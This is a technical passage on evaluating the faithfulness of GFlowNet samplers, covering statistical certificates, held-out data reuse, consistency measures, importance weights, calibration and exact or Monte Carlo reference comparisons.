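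| Bad fraction to rule out | Clean draws, one source | Clean draws from each of two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 36,887 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 3.7 million |

These numbers assume that no draw is bad. A developer who wants to allow for one bad draw has to plan a larger test from the start, with about 4,700 draws to rule out a bad-draw rate of one in a thousand from one source. The draws also have to be independent. A Markov chain, which moves from each object to a similar one, may need many more steps to provide the same evidence. For samplers that take data as input, each data set counts as one trial, so showing that the sampler fails on fewer than 1% of data sets takes 299 data sets with no failures.

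The bad fraction weights each object by its probability, so a sampler can pass a test with 3,000 draws even if it never produces a hypothesis that should appear once in a million draws. If that hypothesis matters, the developer can run the backward policy from it and use the formula for a single object.

### When the target draws come from the sampler's own discoveries

In real problems, developers usually can't sample from the target distribution, which is why they train a GFlowNet. On their trees and grids, Lei and colleagues used the true target distribution. On the RNA task, they used a buffer of the 10,000 highest-reward sequences that the sampler had found, about 0.004% of the 268,435,456 possible. They drew sequences from this buffer in proportion to reward and ran the backward policy from each one.

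The certificate then covers only the objects in the buffer. It compares the sampler's relative probabilities for those objects with the target's, and does not measure how often the sampler produces anything else. If the buffer held only A and B from the four-object example, the earlier sampler with $\hat Z$ at 700 would pass perfectly, even though 99% of its output is C and D.

Lei and colleagues state two conditions for extending the certificate to all objects. $\hat Z$ must be close to the total reward in the buffer, and the objects outside the buffer must have little reward in comparison. A developer can check the first condition by adding up the buffer's rewards, which would show that the $\hat Z$ of 700 fails it. The buffer can't provide evidence for the second condition because it concerns objects nobody has found.

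They expect a modest buffer to capture most of the reward in typical applications. This is plausible for the RNA task. To hold half of the total reward, the 10,000 sequences would need an average reward about 27,000 times that of the others. Because the reward is the predicted binding strength raised to the power 20, a prediction about 1.7 times as high would be enough, instead of the 27,000 times needed without the exponent.

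A longer run also gives some direct evidence about what the buffers contained. In it, Lei and colleagues combined their method with a second network that looks for errors. After sampling 5.36% of the space, the combination had found 8,858 of the 8,967 sequences that they had defined as the best. They could calculate the share found because someone had already scored enough sequences to know which were best, which is rarely true of a new problem.

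They then used this run's buffer to compare several training methods, and reported that only methods that both search aggressively and train on backward trajectories reached meaningful bounds. Testing every method on the same buffer is better than testing each on its own trajectories. But the combined method had trained on trajectories from that buffer, so its good result is partly due to data leakage.

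### Pausing training to collect evidence

Lei and colleagues built the certificate into training. Each batch contains 16 trajectories from the sampler and 16 from the backward policy. The two sampling terms from a single batch add up to 0.46 at 95% confidence, so a useful certificate needs many batches. Batches from before and after an update can't simply be pooled, because they test different samplers.

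The algorithm therefore pauses training when the residuals are small enough that only a shortage of samples keeps the bound above its target. It continues to draw trajectories from the unchanged network, and resumes training if a large residual turns up. (The pseudocode makes the pause depend on the "first term" of the bound, which as printed is a sampling term. Pausing makes sense only if it means the residual part.)

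Even if every residual were zero, their target of 0.01 would take 738 draws from each source, or 47 batches without an update. If the residuals accounted for half of that 0.01, each would have to be below 0.0025, and the number of draws would double. This helps explain why only the regular tree stopped early.

The algorithm waits until the buffer has stopped changing before it calculates the bound, which on the RNA task meant ten rounds without a new entry. The buffer may be stable because the search has found the best objects, or because the sampler has collapsed and no longer finds anything new, so the wait gives little protection against collapse.

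Lei and colleagues compared their bounds with the measured error in longer runs. Besides the certificate, they tracked an estimate based on the average padding over 1,000 backward trajectories. The average can miss rare trajectories that need heavy padding, so this estimate is not a guarantee. On the tree, where they could calculate the total variation distance exactly, the estimate stayed just above it. On the grids, both the estimate and the certificate followed the measured error but were more conservative on the larger grid. Sampling noise inflates the measured error there, so the true gap was probably wider than the plots show.

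On the RNA task, the measured error stopped improving even with 100,000 samples, while the bounds continued to fall. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds remain informative when direct measurement fails. That may be right, since 100,000 samples are very few compared with 268 million sequences. But no independent measurement showed that the bounds were accurate, and the bounds covered only the buffer. The grid and RNA comparisons each used a single training run. The ranges in the plots come from repeating the 1,000 backward draws five times, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

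They add that even ten draws worked for estimating the bound on simpler tasks. About a third of the time, ten draws from the target would miss a region with 10% of the probability. That miss rate may be acceptable for monitoring a training run, but not for deciding whether to rely on the sampler.

### Reusing a test set

The calculations so far assume that the developer uses the test set once. In practice, teams often test a model, change it and test it again on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why this weakens the evidence in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Each result carries some information about the particular test set. If the next model depends on that result, it is no longer independent of the test set, and the usual guarantees fail. Their examples of such reuse include tuning settings and checking a stopping condition.

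Reusing trajectories from a GFlowNet's sampler is easy to avoid, because generating new ones takes little compute and each new version of the sampler needs its own anyway. Draws from the target are scarce, so a developer will be tempted to reuse them.

Dwork and colleagues give a simple way to account for reuse. If all the earlier answers fit into k bits, the developer could have seen at most $2^k$ different sets of answers, and each could have led to a different model. Making the guarantee hold for all of these models means dividing the allowed failure probability α by $2^k$. For the certificate, each earlier yes-or-no answer about whether the largest residual was below c therefore adds 0.69 to log(1/α).

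The table shows how many target draws are then needed to rule out a bad fraction of one in a thousand at α = 0.025.

| Use of the same target draws | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| One test | 3,700 |
| Twenty samplers, all fixed before the first test | 6,700 |
| Twenty earlier answers, with at most two failures | 9,000 |
| Twenty earlier answers, with any number of failures | 17,600 |

The third row needs less test data than the fourth because answers that are nearly always "pass" reveal little about the test set. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method uses this idea, and it suits residuals because it allows any yes-or-no question about the test set, including one about a maximum.

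Their other method, Thresholdout, takes a quantity between 0 and 1 and compares its average on the training data with its average on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that the test average is close to it. Otherwise it returns the test average with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. Squared residuals have no upper limit, so Thresholdout can't average them, but a developer could use it to track the share of trajectories whose residual exceeds c.

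Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of the test set's size. Similarly, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), any efficient method of answering arbitrary questions chosen in response to earlier answers needs an amount of data that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

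These limits describe the worst case, and reuse has done less harm on image benchmarks. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the new images were selected. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from reuse.

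However, image benchmarks are only a rough guide to held-out residuals. Their scores are averages over thousands of images, so learning about a few images barely changes the score. Lei and colleagues' certificate depends on the worst trajectory, so fixing that one trajectory can turn a failure into a pass. Benchmark users also don't normally train on the test images, whereas a GFlowNet developer can easily add a failed test object to the replay buffer. Reusing a test set could therefore do more damage here, although nobody seems to have measured this.

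### Errors in the residual itself

Testing on new trajectories can't reveal a mistake in the test formula. Always using the plain trajectory residual as that formula guards against the loss that omits the reward constraint.

That remedy doesn't work if the reward code is wrong. Suppose the code is meant to score a hypothesis against 200 observations but reads only the first 100. The sampler learns the target distribution for half of the data, and the test uses the same code to compute the back counts. Every held-out residual could then be zero, and Lei and colleagues' certificate would guarantee that the sampler's distribution is close to the wrong target.

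## Consistency measures kept out of training

The balance loss uses the reward code, the two policies and the learned total $\hat Z$. Several measures leave out some of these, so they can catch failures that the loss misses. They remain separate evidence only while nobody trains on them or uses them to choose between samplers.

### Comparing objects within small groups

Silva and colleagues designed flow consistency in subgraphs, a measure that compares the sampler with the reward inside small random groups of objects. It therefore requires neither $Z$ nor $\hat Z$.

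1. Draw a small group S of objects, using a rule that gives every group of that size some chance.
2. For each object x in the group, compute $P_\top(x)$, or estimate it from backward trajectories if many routes lead to x.
3. Rescale the sampler's probabilities so that they add up to one within the group, and do the same with the rewards.
4. Take the total variation distance between the two sets of numbers, and average it over many groups.

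In symbols, with $P_\top(S)$ and $R(S)$ for the totals over the group,

$$\mathrm{FCS} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac12 \sum_{x \in S} \left| \frac{P_\top(x)}{P_\top(S)} - \frac{R(x)}{R(S)} \right|\right]$$

For the four-object sampler that swapped C and D, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in the group {C, D} normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. The rewards of 2 and 1 normalize to 2/3 and 1/3, so the distance is 1/3. The distance is zero in the group {A, B}. It averages 0.15 over all six pairs and 0.126 over the four groups of three. With all four objects in one group, the measure equals the total variation distance, 0.1.

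Silva and colleagues prove that the group measure is zero exactly when the sampler is faithful. Like the theorem about residuals, this result requires every group to have some chance of being drawn. On two tasks small enough for the total variation distance to be computed, the group measure's rank correlation with that distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. The group measure took up to a thousand times less computation.

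For the sets, they used 32 groups of at most 128 objects. That is at most 4,096 objects out of the 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 items from 32. They also prove a bound for m groups of β objects drawn from N, which holds with confidence 1 − α:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\top,\pi) \le \widehat{\mathrm{FCS}} + \frac{N}{2\beta}\,\max_{S}\left|P_\top(S)-\pi(S)\right| + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{m}}$$

With 32 groups and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.43. The middle term depends on the largest discrepancy over all possible groups, which nobody can check. For the sets, this term multiplies that discrepancy by more than two million. The practical case for the measure therefore depends on the two correlations.

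Silva and colleagues compared networks with and without the reward constraint on three tasks, which involved sets, multisets and DNA sequences. The constrained network scored as more faithful on the group measure in all three. The number of high-reward objects found and the average reward of the best ones were higher for the variants without the constraint. The main developer of one variant confirmed by email that his published code for the set task had omitted the constraint.

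The measure still uses the reward code and, for objects with many routes, both policies. If the backward policy rarely picks the routes the sampler uses, the estimate of $P_\top(x)$ will usually be too low.

The rule for drawing groups matters more. Groups drawn from the sampler's own output would rarely contain an object that it almost never produces. Drawing uniformly from all objects would expose the collapsed samplers on Lei and colleagues' larger grid, where one cell in 16 has a high reward, so a group of 128 would contain about eight such cells. On their RNA task, only 8,967 of 268 million sequences counted as the best, so 4,096 uniform draws would contain none of them about 87% of the time. A developer could get a flattering score by choosing a rule that misses the sampler's errors.

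### Average reward as an accuracy score

The accuracy measure on which the variants without the reward constraint scored perfectly comes from *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023). They divided the average reward of a sampler's output by the average reward under the target distribution, $\sum_x R(x)^2/Z$. Later work capped this ratio at 100%.

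Shen and colleagues looked at the average reward because they suspected that trained GFlowNets produce too many low-reward objects. They built five benchmarks on which they could calculate the target average. Networks trained with the trajectory-level loss reached the target on three. On the other two, which involved DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins, the networks settled at 98.0% and 78.3% of the target. The best of the proposed improvements reached only 80.2% on the harder one.

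On the easier of the two tasks, training drew 800,000 sequences from a space of 65,536, an average of more than twelve draws per sequence. But each sequence has 128 trajectories, so training covered at most a tenth of the 8.4 million trajectories. Shen and colleagues warn that developers usually don't know the target average, so they may stop when training converges without noticing that the sampler still produces too many poor objects.

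An average clearly below the target proves that the sampler is unfaithful, but a matching average is little evidence that it is faithful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the averages can match even when every object's probability is wrong. In the four-object example, the target average is 3, so a sampler that produces only B scores 100% despite a total variation distance of 0.7. The sampler that swapped C and D scores lower, at 97%, even though its distance is only 0.1.

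Shen and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of sampled rewards with the target's, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of whether samples fit a distribution. The test rules out the sampler that produces only B, but it cannot distinguish objects with equal rewards. A sampler stuck in one of 16 identical corners of a grid would pass if it sampled correctly within that corner.

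The only part of the loss that this score uses is the reward code. A developer can raise the score by steering the sampler towards high rewards, which many training methods do anyway. On one RNA task, Kim and colleagues' local search method raised it from 33% to 87%. Much of that gain is probably a real improvement, since the original sampler was far below the target average. The score cannot show whether the new sampler also overproduces some high-reward objects and neglects others.

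### Correlation with reward on held-out objects

A developer can also check whether objects with higher rewards have higher probabilities. Holeczek and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

1. Collect a validation set of representative objects, and score them with the reward function from training.
2. Estimate the sampler's probability for each object from backward trajectories.
3. Compute the correlation between the log probabilities and the log rewards.

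Many papers use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings of samples by probability and by reward. Shen and colleagues point out that it equals 1 whenever a sampler's log probability is a positive multiple of the log reward, although the sampler is faithful only if that multiple is one. A sampler that draws in proportion to the squared reward therefore gets a perfect score.

The table compares three faulty samplers for the four objects.

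| Sampler | Total variation | Group measure, pairs | Average-reward accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D swapped | 0.10 | 0.15 | 97% | 0.80 |
| Proportional to squared reward | 0.13 | 0.12 | 100% | 1.00 |
| B 97% of the time, the others 1% each | 0.67 | 0.30 | 99% | 0.26 |

The squared-reward sampler is farther from the target than the one with the swap, yet it does better on the other three measures. Fitting a line to log probability against log reward would reveal the error, because the slope should be 1 but is 2 for this sampler. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work on small molecules in which the slope after training was 0.58, a sign of too many low-reward objects. Reporting the slope and the scatter around the line takes no extra computation.

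*Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) used GFlowNets to fit simulations to a natural system. In a version small enough to list every candidate, the learned probabilities closely followed the ranking of the exact target but were too high for the highest-scoring candidates. Atanackovic and Bengio also found signs that the state-level loss overweights high-reward objects, even among those hidden from training, but had no coherent explanation for it.

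The validation set also affects the score. A set with many obviously poor objects makes ranking easy. In Atanackovic and Bengio's colour-counting task, the correlation was far higher when computed over all the hidden graphs than over only the best hundred.

Rank correlation is still used. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) reports it on a held-out set, alongside a primary metric that counts distinct high-reward objects.

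The correlation check is related to the loss. If each object has a single trajectory, the difference between its log probability and log reward is the trajectory residual minus log $\hat Z$, so the scatter around a line of slope 1 is the scatter of the residuals.

### Testing one balance condition after training on another

The state-level, step-level and trajectory-level conditions all hold in a perfectly balanced network, but they respond differently to errors. A developer can therefore train on one condition and test on another.

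The easiest case is a network trained on steps, where the trajectory residual on new trajectories catches small step errors that add up.

Training on sub-trajectories leaves a similar gap. In the usual formula, a sub-trajectory of k steps has weight $\lambda^k$, divided by the total weight of all sub-trajectories. With λ at 0.9, the value that Kim and colleagues used, a complete trajectory of 20 steps has only about 0.1% of the weight. A residual of 1 on the complete trajectory then adds about 0.001 to the loss directly.

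The reverse test is less useful, because training on complete trajectories doesn't produce flows through unfinished objects. The developer could define the flow through each state as $\hat Z$ times the probability that the sampler visits it, but this adds little. Hu and colleagues require a flow network to conserve flow at every unfinished object, and call it balanced if the flow into each finished object also equals its reward. Flows defined from visiting probabilities are conserved however bad the sampler is, so the test can fail only at finished objects, where it checks whether $\hat Z\,P_\top(x) = R(x)$.

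Changing the condition also doesn't help when each object takes a single step to build, as in the four-object example, because every condition gives the same residuals. The test uses the same reward code and both policies from training, so it can't catch a mistake in the reward. If the developer copies the code that omits the reward constraint, the test can't catch that mistake either. If the developer responds to a bad result by adding the second condition to the loss, the test is no longer separate from training.

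### Importance weights

Statisticians have long checked approximate samplers with importance weights, which measure how much each draw would have to count to correct the sampler's errors. For a GFlowNet, the weight of a trajectory is

$$w(\tau) = \frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{P_F(\tau)} = \hat Z\,e^{-\delta(\tau)}$$

The weights are thus the residuals in another form, with the learned total removed. On average over the sampler's own draws, they equal Z.

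1. Freeze the sampler, draw trajectories from it and compute their weights.
2. Compute the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is how many perfect draws the weighted sample is worth.
3. Examine the largest weights, because a few huge ones can dominate everything else.

Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, developed the third step for variational inference, another way to approximate a posterior distribution. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights to estimate its shape parameter k. Values below 0.5 indicate a good approximation, and values above 0.7 indicate that the weights are unreliable. Since a GFlowNet with finitely many objects has a largest possible weight, k describes the tail of the sample rather than an infinite tail.

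In the four-object example, the sampler with the swap has weights of 10, 10, 20 and 5, and its effective sample size is 87% of the number of draws. The figure is 83% for the squared-reward sampler and 5% for the one that mostly produces B, so effective sample size ranks the three samplers correctly.

The diagnostic fails when the sampler almost never produces an object that it should produce often. In the earlier example, an object appears once in a million draws but should make up 10% of the output, so the true effective sample size is about one ten-thousandth of the number of draws. But a sample of 1,000 draws would almost always contain only the other objects, which all have equal weights, so the estimated effective sample size would be 100% of the number of draws.

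Importance weights, like the trajectory residual, can raise false alarms. In the earlier example, where the backward policy splits two routes to an object unevenly, the effective sample size for draws of that object is 61% even though the sampler is faithful.

A related check averages the log of the weights and can also use draws from the target. The average over the sampler's draws is at most log Z, and the average over backward trajectories from target draws is at least log Z. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) uses these bounds as complementary metrics, the first to evaluate what the model generates and the second to evaluate how well it covers the target. The gap between them is the symmetric KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. For the sampler with the swap, the true log Z is 2.303 and the bounds are 2.233 and 2.372, a gap of 0.139.

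The upper bound has the usual drawback of needing samples from the target. For Sudoku, *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* instead used three boards per puzzle, the known solution and two corrupted versions, and reweighted them to resemble the target. The result is no longer an upper bound on log Z, because reweighting three boards introduces bias and the boards only cover completions within 20 digit changes of the known solution.

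A developer can improve all these numbers by discarding the largest weights or by drawing trajectories from a sampler that avoids its own errors. If training includes a term that encourages this avoidance, the second happens even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Calibration on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration needs neither trajectories nor $\hat Z$. Talts and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It applies when the reward is a prior times a likelihood and a developer can sample from both.

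1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a data set from that hypothesis.
3. Give the data set to the sampler and collect, say, nine independent hypotheses.
4. Pick a numerical feature, such as the number of arrows in a causal graph, and count how many of the nine have a lower value than the truth. Break ties at random.
5. Repeat this for many data sets. Each count from 0 to 9 should occur equally often.

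The last step works because, given the data, the true hypothesis is a draw from the posterior. A faithful sampler draws its nine hypotheses from the same distribution, so the true hypothesis is equally likely to have any rank among the ten.

A bug might make the reward code count every observation twice. If the posterior is bell-shaped and the prior is weak, the sampler's nine hypotheses would then spread only about 71% as widely as they should. The truth should lie outside their range in 20% of data sets, but would do so in about 33%. A hundred simulated data sets would usually reveal the difference, but every measure that relies on the faulty reward code would miss the bug.

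The previous section's bug, where the code reads only the first 100 of 200 observations, is harder to catch. A posterior based on half the data is too wide, but it is still calibrated because the truth is also a draw from that posterior. The counts of a feature such as the number of arrows would come out even. A sampler that ignored the data and drew from the prior would pass for the same reason.

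The solution is to pick a feature that depends on the data, such as the likelihood of all 200 observations, and compute it with separate code. The true hypothesis would then tend to rank above the sampler's hypotheses, because the simulation used it to generate the 100 observations that the sampler never received. If a developer tests only features of the hypothesis, a sampler that has learned very little can still pass.

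The method is practical mainly for samplers that take a data set as input, since otherwise the developer has to train a new network for each simulated data set. It tests the sampler's average performance over data sets that are plausible under the prior, so the sampler could still fail on the real data set. It doesn't apply to rewards that have no simulator, such as a predicted binding strength raised to a power.

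### When a consistency measure becomes the objective

An experiment in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when developers optimize a consistency check. The researchers wanted to evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so they asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how far the answers broke the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%.

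The size of a violation is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the score is about 0.01. Across a range of models, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The best predictor of accuracy was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of P and Q. Scores on this check had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. Paleka and colleagues note that some of the link arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

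They then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent, without training any weights. For each question, their program generated related questions, got probabilities for all the questions from GPT-4o-mini, and adjusted them until they satisfied the chosen check. The 50% and 60% above would become about 45% and 55%. They applied this up to four times in a row.

The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

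| Check used for the adjustment | Violation of that check, before and after | Violation of the conditional check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
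| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved the check it optimized, but its effect on the other checks and on accuracy varied. Adjusting for negation reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Adjusting for expected evidence, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts given Q and given not-Q, lowered the average violation of every other check and slightly improved accuracy, although the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or the other checks, and that a learning model could "Goodhart" a consistency measure used for training.

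They point out that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to everything. A drift towards 50% might explain why adjusting for negation worsened results on the conditional check, since 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. It can't be the whole explanation, because results also worsened on two checks that a constant 50% would pass.

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, whereas a GFlowNet with zero inconsistency on every group of objects is faithful. Training on the group measure would therefore be less risky, but only if the groups kept changing. If a developer trained the four-object sampler on just two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}, its inconsistency score would be zero as long as it got the ratio right within each pair. It could still produce C or D 99% of the time, which would give a total variation distance of 0.69.

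*Dynamic Backtracking in GFlowNets* (2024) includes a consistency check in its sampling loop. The method partly undoes and rebuilds a batch of objects, and one of its three rules accepts the new batch if the Pearson correlation between probability and reward is higher than before. A high correlation reported for such batches would partly reflect this rule.

Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random or training an adversary to find checks the forecaster will fail. A GFlowNet developer could similarly draw new groups for every test or search for groups with large errors. The developer could also keep at least one measure out of both training and model selection.

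### What each measure shares with the loss

The table starts with the measures that have the most in common with the balance loss.

| Measure | Shared with the loss | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different balance condition | Reward code, both policies, usually $\hat Z$ | Small errors that add up along a trajectory | Mistakes in the reward, untested regions |
| Importance weights | Reward code, both policies | Underproduced objects that appear in the sample | Objects that the sampler almost never draws |
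| Correlation on held-out objects | Reward code, both policies | Objects ranked in the wrong order | Too much probability on high rewards, unless the slope is reported |
| Flow consistency in subgraphs | Reward code, both policies | Wrong relative probabilities, including those caused by a missing reward constraint | Errors on objects outside the groups |
| Average reward | Reward code | Too many low-reward objects | Any error that leaves the average unchanged |
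| Simulation-based calibration | Prior and likelihood, but not necessarily their code | Hypotheses that are too narrowly or widely spread, some mistakes in the reward code | Samplers that ignore data, unless the tested feature depends on the data |

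## Evaluators built separately from the sampler

Most consistency measures use the sampler's own policies, and nearly all use its reward code. To avoid relying on either, a developer can build an evaluator, a separate program or model used only to judge the sampler's output. An evaluator can be independent of the sampler in some ways and not in others.

### What independence consists of

Each kind of separation removes a different failure.

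| Separate | Failure that this removes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The test repeats the sampler's errors because it relies on the sampler's own probabilities or $\hat Z$ |
| Data | A region that training never reached is missing from the test too |
| Gradients | Training pushes the sampler towards outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts |
| Selection | The developer keeps whichever sampler happens to pass |
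| People | The same misunderstanding of the reward ends up in both programs |

Giving the evaluator its own weights is the easiest way to separate it from the sampler, but it often adds little. A standard graph network cannot distinguish certain pairs of graphs whatever its weights, so the evaluator may also need a different architecture.

Choosing samplers by their evaluation results can undo the other precautions, even if no sampler is trained on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator passes 10% of faulty samplers. If a developer submits 20 samplers with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

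Having a different person write the evaluator helps most with mistakes in the reward. A developer who believes that a data file has 100 observations when it has 200 will probably make the same mistake in the evaluator. Someone else working from the written specification is more likely to catch it.

### Listing every object

A program can compute the target distribution exactly if the problem is small enough. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) does this for causal graphs with five variables.

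1. They generated a random five-variable network and drew 100 observations from it.
2. They computed the reward of all 29,281 possible graphs and divided each by the total, which gave the exact posterior.
3. They trained a GFlowNet on the same reward with a step-level loss, then sampled graphs from it.
4. They compared the two distributions on structural features, such as the probability of an arrow or a directed path between two variables.

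They repeated this for 20 networks, and the sampler's feature probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones. This is good evidence about the features but weaker evidence about whole graphs. Suppose the posterior gives probability one half to a graph with the arrows A→B and C→D, and one half to a graph with no arrows. A sampler that always draws a graph with exactly one of these arrows, each half the time, would match every arrow and path probability, but its total variation distance from the posterior would be 1.

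A program can avoid this problem by also computing the sampler's exact probability for every object. It goes through the states in construction order and finds the probability of visiting each one by adding the contributions from the states that lead to it. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) used this method on several grids, including one with 262,144 cells, and reported exact total variation distances. The calculation needs the forward policy and the rewards, but not the backward policy or $\hat Z$.

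Enumeration quickly becomes impossible as graphs grow. Deleu and colleagues put the limit at five variables. Six variables allow about 3.8 million graphs, which a computer could still list, but ten allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$, which would take more than 130,000 years to list at a million graphs per second.

Good results on five variables may not carry over to larger problems, because some failures depend on size. Training can easily visit all 29,281 graphs, so a test at that size will rarely reveal an unreached region. Trajectories also add at most ten arrows, compared with up to 1,225 for 50 variables, so step errors have little room to add up. With 50 variables, Deleu and colleagues found that results varied more, which they partly attribute to the network underfitting. They also found training harder with more observations, because the posterior becomes more sharply peaked and adding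 one arrow can change the reward enormously.

On larger problems, a sampler can still be compared with an exact reference for part of the answer. In 2007, Eaton and Murphy computed exact posterior probabilities for individual arrows from a set of 5,400 protein measurements. Deleu and colleagues scored methods on the same data by how well their arrow probabilities separated the arrows in an accepted reference graph from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816 and the GFlowNet 0.700. A faithful sampler would have scored about the same as the exact posterior, so the gap suggests that the GFlowNet was unfaithful, although part of the gap could come from differences in scoring between the two papers.

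When no exact posterior is available, researchers often compare samples with the graph that generated the data or with an accepted reference graph. This does not test faithfulness, because a correct posterior may be spread over many graphs. On a smaller set of protein data, Deleu and colleagues counted how many arrows must be added, removed or reversed to turn each method's sampled graphs into a reference graph with 17 arrows. The best of seven methods averaged 18.14 changes, but its 1,000 samples contained only two distinct graphs. An empty graph needs 17 changes, which is fewer than the average for any of the seven methods.

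For graphs of ten and fifteen variables, Niu and colleagues used the group measure of Silva and colleagues. They incorrectly describe it as an unbiased estimate of total variation distance. For the four-object sampler, whose distance is 0.1, the measure averages 0.15 over pairs. With ten variables, their 32 groups of 128 graphs covered about one graph in $10^{15}$.

A developer can make small exact tests more informative by running them at several sizes. There are 25 graphs with three variables, 543 with four, 29,281 with five and about 3.8 million with six. If the error grows steadily across these sizes, a good result at five variables is weak evidence of a good result at twenty.

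### Monte Carlo references with bounds on both sides

Markov chain Monte Carlo can produce reference samples when there are too many objects to list. It starts from one object, repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing an arrow, and accepts or rejects each change based on the rewards. In the long run, it visits objects in proportion to their reward. It shares only the reward function with the GFlowNet, and someone else can reimplement that function.

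It is hard to know when the run has been long enough. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, note that sampling every high-probability region can take exponentially longer when these regions are small and far apart. A common check is to start several chains in different places and compare them, but this fails if they all start near the same peak.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) shows how to bound log Z from above and below for simulated data.

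1. As in simulation-based calibration, draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate a data set from it, which makes the hypothesis an exact posterior draw for that data set.
2. For the forward run, start from a new draw from the prior. Raise the exponent on the likelihood from 0 to 1 in many small steps, and make a Monte Carlo move after each one.
3. At each step, record the factor by which the change in exponent multiplies the current hypothesis's score. The product of these factors is an estimate of Z that is correct on average.
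4. For the reverse run, start from the exact posterior draw and lower the exponent from 1 to 0. The product now estimates 1/Z.

A positive estimate that is correct on average can only rarely be far too high. The chance that the log of the forward estimate exceeds log Z by more than b is below $e^{-b}$, or about 5% for b = 3. By the same argument, the reverse run rarely gives a value far below log Z. When the two values agree to within 1, Grosse and colleagues treat the result as ground truth.

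The upper bound is harder to get because it requires evidence that there is no more reward elsewhere, while a lower bound only requires finding regions with a lot of reward. The exact posterior draw provides that evidence. Starting the reverse run from the GFlowNet's own output would remove the guarantee, because the supposed upper bound could be too low if the sampler had missed an important region.

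A developer can train the GFlowNet on the same simulated data and compare its learned total, $\hat Z$, with the two bounds. If the sampler covers only one of 16 equally rewarded regions, log $\hat Z$ will be about 2.8 too low, which the comparison should reveal. If it misses an object that should make up 10% of the output, log $\hat Z$ will be only about 0.1 too low, and bounds that agree to within 1 are too coarse to detect that.

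The forward run also ends at a hypothesis that can serve as a reference sample. In *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) proved that the expected gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the symmetric KL divergence between the distribution of these samples and the true posterior. They tested how closely the gap matches this divergence on three small targets, each a grid of 49 cells. The table shows the results for 1,000 intermediate distributions.

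| Target | Actual symmetric divergence | Bound from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random, gentle differences | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Four regions separated by a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Random, extreme differences | 1.84 | 2.31 |

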